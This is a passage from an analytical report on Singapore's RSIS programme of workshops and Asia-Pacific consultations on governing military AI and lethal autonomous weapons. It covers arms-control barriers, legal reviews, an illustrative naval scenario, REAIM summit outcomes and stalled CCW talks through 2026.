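At the second workshop, RSIS asked participants what they expected. The warm-up was the Polak Game, named after the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak, who argued that a society's image of the future affects what it becomes. In the usual version, people line up across a room from most pessimistic to most optimistic, then step forward or back according to how much influence they think they have. This sorts them into four groups, such as pessimists who believe they can change things, and the groups explain their views to each other. RSIS asked about countries' influence instead of participants' own.

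Most participants were pessimistic about the effect of disruptive technologies on arms control, and most thought that countries had limited influence over it. Their reasons were that private companies drive the technology and that treaties only react to it. But some pointed out that states decide how to use technology in war, and that many of these companies have close ties to governments.

Participants then identified seven barriers to arms control:

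- a lack of political will
- a lack of trust between states
- geopolitical tensions and strategic competition
- gaps in knowledge between technical experts and policymakers
- unequal access to resources and technology
- the dual-use nature of the technology
- ambiguities in international law

They ranked geopolitical tensions and dual use as the most critical barriers. RSIS does not report how they voted or how close the other barriers came. The categories also overlap, because states that compete strategically usually distrust each other and lack the will to compromise. The first three barriers could therefore be a single problem.

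To deal with the top two, participants recommended more dialogue with companies, armed forces and rival states. They generally thought that legally binding instruments might not be the most effective option, because the world also needs to benefit from these technologies. They preferred to develop norms through political declarations, national strategies and regional groupings, and wanted help for states that lacked expertise.

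The reason they gave is weak, because a treaty can prohibit a weapon and leave civilian uses of the same technology alone, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemistry. Dual use is a much better argument against relying on inspections than against a ban. The Biological Weapons Convention's ban remained in force after an attempt in the 1990s to add inspections failed. Damico had mentioned in his keynote that the attempt failed partly because states could not agree on how to inspect dual-use industries, and partly because they feared for commercial secrets.

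The stronger argument for norms is that states can adopt them without unanimity, which matters when one government can block a treaty. But geopolitical competition is also a barrier to norms, as the American vote in 2025 shows.

The preference may also not have been entirely the participants' own. RSIS had suggested that they read one of its papers beforehand, on barriers to new arms control for AI. The previous afternoon, they had heard a senior official from Singapore's Ministry of Defence recommend openness to codes of conduct and political declarations.

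### From 2024 to 2025

That official was Brigadier-General Ng Pak Shun, who closed the first day. Besides warning against a single approach to regulation, he said that new technologies bring benefits as well as risks, and that small states must have a place in the talks alongside large ones because many more countries can now obtain the technology. He was more favourable to treaties than the workshop was. He called norms and declarations "low-hanging fruits" that states could agree on before working towards more formal regulation. As an example of Singapore's flexibility, he cited its support for both a British and a Russian proposal for UN working groups on space security, which it regarded as complementary.

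The third conference, "Strengthening Governance", took place in November 2025. RSIS intended it to move from understanding the problems to finding practical solutions. The keynote speaker was Anupam Ray, India's former ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva. He organised his talk around three questions: what disruptive technologies are and how states are trying to regulate them, what arms control contributes to international governance, and how far it has got with emerging technologies. RSIS reports these questions but not his answers, which would have been interesting to compare with Damico's because Brazil was pressing for a treaty on LAWS and India had opposed the UN resolution that Brazil supported.

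Four panels followed. One examined how disruptive technologies change the speed and character of war, and another how AI is combining with other military technologies. A third covered the overlap between space and cyber operations. The last was devoted to private companies, which can help arms and dangerous technology spread but can also help govern them. Companies had come up on nearly every panel the year before, in 2024.

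RSIS does not say what practical solutions the participants found. It published its full report on the 2024 conference within eleven weeks, but in July 2026 its page for the Programme still had no report on the 2025 conference.

In his closing remarks in 2025, Colonel Daxson Yap argued, as Ng had the year before, for using a variety of tools and including everyone with a stake in the outcome. In RSIS's summary, he did not repeat Ng's point about benefits and risks, but instead urged states to redouble their efforts to uphold global rules and norms as geopolitical divisions deepened. The United States had voted against the UN's military AI resolution days earlier. Yap may not have had that vote in mind, but a small state that relies on non-binding norms has good reason to worry when a major power stops supporting them.

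## Consultations with Asia-Pacific officials

The Programme has helped to run three meetings for officials. One in February 2024 was about military AI in general, one in February 2025 was about LAWS and IHL, and one at some point in 2025 was about confidence-building measures. The participants worked for governments that vote on these subjects at the UN, so their views are more direct evidence of what states will accept than a conference panel's views. But the published accounts don't name the governments behind particular views.

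### The 2024 consultation on military AI

Singapore's Ministry of Defence hosted the REAIM Regional Consultations for Asia on 26 and 27 February 2024, in partnership with the Netherlands and South Korea. The Programme organised the event with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva-based organisation that mediates conflicts. According to RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024), defence and foreign affairs officials from 15 countries, including Singapore, took part.

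It was the first of five regional meetings held before the second REAIM summit, in Seoul that September. It was meant to bring more Asian governments into the discussion and let them compare national policies. Brigadier-General Frederick Choo, who was about to become the ministry's deputy secretary for policy, gave the keynote. He said countries needed to be aware of AI's risks to benefit from it, and that governing it required cooperation between and within countries.

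The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue ran a forecasting exercise on the first day, and the consultation itself took place on the second. Across the series, the forecasting exercises dealt with practical problems such as buying AI surveillance systems from abroad and making military decisions quickly during a crisis.

Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher, attended all five consultations and compared the regions in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024). She reports that the sea was a central and contentious subject in Asia. Governments wanted AI to help them watch their maritime borders, and they were interested in autonomous vessels because a ship far from land can easily lose contact with its operators. Since systems bought abroad might not suit local waters, officials insisted on acceptance tests, in which the buyer checks that a system works in local conditions before putting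 it into service. Many also thought AI's effect on maritime law needed more study.

Asian officials particularly emphasized realistic monitoring and enforcement, with technical experts supplying the evidence. This is hard to do because an inspector can learn little about a weapon's software from outside.

Some governments were most worried about AI reaching "malicious" actors, others about harm to civilians, and others about nuclear and regional stability. They also disagreed about bans. Some wanted to prohibit highly destructive uses but allow systems meant only to "neutralize" an opponent. This exception is hard to assess because "neutralize" could mean jamming a drone or sinking a ship. Other governments preferred to judge each case separately, to avoid losing useful technology to a blanket ban.

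Afina attributes most of these positions to "some" states, so a reader cannot tell whether the 15 participating governments were evenly split or one disagreed with the other 14.

### The 2025 consultation on autonomous weapons

The consultation with UNIDIR from 11 to 13 February 2025, for officials from 16 countries, followed similar meetings in The Hague, Brasília and Pretoria.

Rena Lee, a Singaporean ambassador, gave the keynote. She had presided over the UN negotiations that produced a 2023 treaty on marine life in the high seas, and she drew on that experience to argue that arms control could progress even on a technical and contested subject. But the high seas conference could have adopted its treaty by a two-thirds vote if consensus had failed, an option the CCW talks don't have.

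The first day had three panels. One explained what LAWS can and cannot do and why armed forces want them, another covered the law, and the last described efforts to govern them.

The legal panel covered the rules that apply before, during and after an attack, a division UNIDIR also used in its report on the four consultations. Before an attack, the main duty is legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Commanders must call off an attack under way if the target turns out not to be military or the expected harm to civilians becomes excessive. Afterwards, states must investigate possible violations.

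A commander needs to know when an attack begins, and this matters much more with a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) than with a rifle. *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Afina, 2025) reports that many participants thought an attack with a LAWS included activating the weapon and letting it search, as well as firing. On this view, a commander who releases a weapon for twelve hours has an attacker's duties throughout that time.

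Participants generally agreed that legal reviews of weapons are important, though many states said they lacked the money, staff or expertise to conduct them properly. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and India have not joined Additional Protocol I, so they have no treaty obligation under Article 36 to review their weapons, although they can still do so voluntarily.

On the second day, the officials worked through four scenarios, including ones on land and at sea. They considered how to comply with IHL when choosing targets, who would be accountable, and what human oversight would involve. Diplomats in UNIDIR's series particularly valued hearing military officers explain how an operation would work in practice.

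### An invented scenario at sea

Neither RSIS's account nor UNIDIR's report sets out the scenarios, so the one below is an illustration with invented figures.

Two countries are at war. One navy sends an armed uncrewed boat, which it bought abroad, to patrol a stretch of sea for twelve hours and sink enemy missile boats. After three hours the enemy jams the radio link, and the boat continues alone, as its makers intended. In the sixth hour it sinks a fishing boat and kills the crew.

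Suppose the boat's software recognises 95% of missile boats but also mistakes 1% of fishing boats for missile boats. The manufacturer tested it in an area with four missile boats and 40 fishing boats. On average it would pick out 3.8 missile boats and 0.4 fishing boats, so about nine in ten of its targets would be lawful. The navy then uses it in a fishing ground with four missile boats and 400 fishing boats. On average it still picks out 3.8 missile boats, but also four fishing boats, so slightly more than half of its targets are civilian. The error rates are the same, but there are ten times as many fishing boats to misidentify. A test in local waters would have revealed the problem.

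Local customs can raise the error rate. Afina gives the example of herders who carry guns to protect their livestock. Software that treats a gun as the sign of a fighter could target these herders, or fishermen who carry rifles against pirates. A fishing crew that radios the navy's position to the enemy is a harder case. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but states disagreed about what counts as direct participation long before anyone proposed LAWS, and better data cannot resolve that disagreement.

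People cannot oversee an autonomous boat once its communications link fails. An officer on shore might learn in the fifth hour that a fishing fleet has entered the area. The law would then require her to suspend the attack if she expected excessive civilian harm, but she could not send the boat the order. If the navy had required a person to approve each shot, the fishing crew would probably have survived, but the enemy could have stopped the boat from fighting by jamming the link. Participants also discussed limits that commanders set in advance, such as geofencing, which confines a weapon to a fixed area. They wanted commanders to ask first whether the operation needed an autonomous weapon.

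Investigators would want the boat's sensor records, its software version and evidence of what the commander knew about fishing traffic. Participants worried that systems based on machine learning might leave too little usable evidence, and that it could be hard even to establish that a LAWS had carried out an attack. They suggested that armed forces document each decision and stop using a suspect system until the investigation ends. Some saw no special accountability problem, because responsibility rests with whoever deployed the weapon knowing its limits. This argument is convincing if the commander knew about the 1% error rate and the 400 boats, but much less so if the seller told her only that the system had passed its tests.

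One possible safeguard RSIS mentions is building LAWS that deactivate or destroy themselves. A 1907 Hague convention applies this idea to drifting contact mines, banning them unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Under a similar rule, the boat would have shut down in the fourth hour, before it met the fishing crew.

Self-deactivation would prevent a weapon from fighting on long after the commander's information had gone out of date, but not from making a mistaken attack in the first three hours. It would also let the enemy disarm the boat by jamming it, so a navy would be tempted to allow a much longer delay than an hour. A deactivated boat full of explosives is a danger to shipping, and the enemy might capture it. Self-destruction largely avoids those problems but could destroy the records that investigators need, and a jammed boat could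 not transmit them first.

### What should an outcome document say?

On the third day, the officials discussed how to characterise LAWS, what measures would help armies comply with IHL, and what kind of document the consultations might produce. Afina describes the arguments from all four regions together, so it is unclear which views prevailed in Singapore.

How a weapon was characterised mattered because participants often based their legal judgement on its purpose. Some thought weapons that attack people were much harder to justify than weapons that attack equipment. Others thought the difference was not decisive. Sinking a missile boat, for example, may also kill its crew. Context also matters, because the same explosive charge can be acceptable in open country and excessive in a city.

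Participants took three broad positions on the law:

- LAWS can never comply with IHL and are therefore already illegal.
- Existing law is sufficient, and whether a use is legal depends on the circumstances.
- A treaty should confirm that some LAWS are illegal but leave room for others, which might even help armies to comply with the law.

The officials were more comfortable discussing practical measures than trying to agree on what the law means. This is understandable, since governments can support geofencing whether they want a treaty or oppose one. But two armies could adopt the same measure and still disagree about whether an attack was lawful.

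All four consultations barely covered defenders' duty under IHL to protect civilians from attacks, for instance by keeping military sites away from crowded areas where feasible. This would be a difficult subject for Singapore, a densely populated city-state with little room to separate the two.

The participants looked at two models for an outcome document. The Montreux Document of 2008, on private military companies, restates governments' legal obligations and lists good practices without creating new law. Legal experts wrote the Tallinn Manual, on cyber warfare, so no government has to accept it. States saw a choice between a general text that many governments would support and a detailed one that fewer would, and many of them wanted to pursue both.

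The Montreux model suits LAWS better. Governments can join it one by one, which avoids the veto in the CCW talks. Its list of good practices also resembles what the participants found easiest to discuss. Its weakness is that governments can decide not to join.

Afina's report came out in April 2025 and is the main published result of the consultations. It lists possible measures and open questions but is not an agreed interpretation of the law. Britain, one of the countries that consider existing law adequate, paid for the publication, but the report also includes the case for a treaty.

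### The workshop on confidence-building measures

RSIS has published very little about the third meeting. Its review of 2025 mentions the workshop in a single phrase, with no date, partners, attendance or conclusions. The review's selective list of the year's events includes the Programme's November conference but not the workshop.

If an uncrewed patrol boat comes close to a foreign warship in peacetime, the warship's captain cannot tell whether the boat is following an order, malfunctioning or about to attack. Neighbouring navies could agree on a signal that identifies a vessel as uncrewed, or on a telephone number to call when one behaves unexpectedly. These measures are easier to accept than inspections because neither would require a navy to reveal its software.

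Singapore also has relevant experience in cybersecurity. From 2021 to 2025, it chaired a UN working group on the subject, whose discussions included confidence-building measures. Singapore's Ministry of Defence (MINDEF, 2025) reports that the group adopted its final report by consensus and set up a permanent successor. RSIS does not say whether the workshop drew on this experience.

### What the consultations fed into

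The 2025 consultation has the most direct connection to the CCW talks. UNIDIR scheduled an event to present the findings at the Palais des Nations in Geneva on 7 March 2025, three weeks after the Singapore meeting and during a session of the CCW's expert group. UNIDIR's *The application of international humanitarian law in relation to lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists a speaker from Singapore on the programme. Delegates could hear the results while working on their draft text, but this does not show that the results led to changes in it.

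UNIDIR used the 2024 consultation in its comparison of the regions, and the organisers intended it to inform the Seoul summit. In the summit's Blueprint for Action, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, governments encourage legal reviews, confidence-building measures and exchanges of good practice. The Programme's two meetings for officials in 2025 covered the same subjects. Singapore had co-hosted the summit, so it is reasonable to see the meetings as putting parts of the Blueprint into practice, though RSIS does not describe them that way. The 2024 consultation's influence on the Blueprint is harder to show, because officials in several regions had raised similar points and no provision can be traced to the Singapore meeting in particular.

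In RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), Harjani, the Programme's coordinator, welcomed the Blueprint's provisions on human control over nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data governance. But he objected that it did not explain how governments should carry them out or build the necessary expertise, and that nobody had committed any resources. He proposed working groups on particular subjects, each led by one of the summit's five co-hosts and supported by the Global Commission on REAIM. Countries that had endorsed the Blueprint would pay for the commission's larger role.

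Harjani also suggested making the regional consultations permanent, because they had given smaller and poorer countries a voice. The Programme had helped to run one of them and so stood to benefit, but the argument is still a good one. Only three members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had endorsed the Blueprint (Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines), and he thought governments might prefer to pay for regional work over which they had more influence. He acknowledged that ASEAN's principle of non-interference would make it difficult to introduce measures such as legal reviews.

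He got part of what he wanted when Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held a second round of five regional consultations before the next summit, this time with France, Kenya and Pakistan as partners. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) describes that round as building on the 2024 consultations, which had therefore become a model for later ones. However, the consultations are not yet a permanent arrangement, and the second round does not provide the resources he had called for.

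### What came later

ASEAN's defence ministers issued a joint statement on AI in defence in late February 2025, about two weeks after the LAWS consultation. That consultation is unlikely to have directly influenced the statement, since officials usually draft such texts well in advance. The 2024 consultation is a more plausible influence because it covered the same broad subject, but the shared subject is not evidence of a link. The statement is significant because the ministers issued it collectively, and most of their governments had not endorsed the Blueprint. In August, RSIS published *AI in Defence* (2025), a paper on what the ministers' cooperation should do next.

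REAIM lost support at its third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 attending countries signed its 20 principles on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. In the text, "Pathways to Action", Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the other signatories said it was time to start putting the earlier principles into practice, a point close to Harjani's criticism of the Blueprint.

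More countries signed later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, still well short of the 60 or more that endorsed the Blueprint. Singapore and the Philippines signed but Brunei did not, so support within ASEAN fell from three countries to two. Elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific, only Australia, Japan, Pakistan and South Korea signed. The consultations may have kept some governments interested but did not produce broad support in the region.

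Neither the United States nor China endorsed the text. RSIS (2026) noted that at least one of them had supported each earlier summit document, and doubted whether there would be a fourth summit. Several people at the summit told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). This suggests that Harjani's diagnosis was incomplete, because money and working groups could help countries that want to implement the principles but would do little to ease tension between allies.

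Participants in UNIDIR's consultations were divided over whether existing IHL was sufficient, and the CCW talks remain stuck on the same question. States were still arguing over it when the expert group met from 2 to 6 March 2026, according to RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Løvold reported that the talks then failed in November to produce a mandate for treaty negotiations. Three months before the March session, Liu's *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the "Killer Robots" Debate* (2025) had urged the region's governments to get more involved.

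The UN General Assembly offers another route to a treaty on LAWS. It decides by majority, so no single state could stop it from opening negotiations, although Russia and the United States could refuse to join the treaty. Its 2024 resolution on LAWS led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to countries outside the CCW. UNIDIR's regional meetings had also included such countries. The Assembly adopted another resolution on the subject in 2025.
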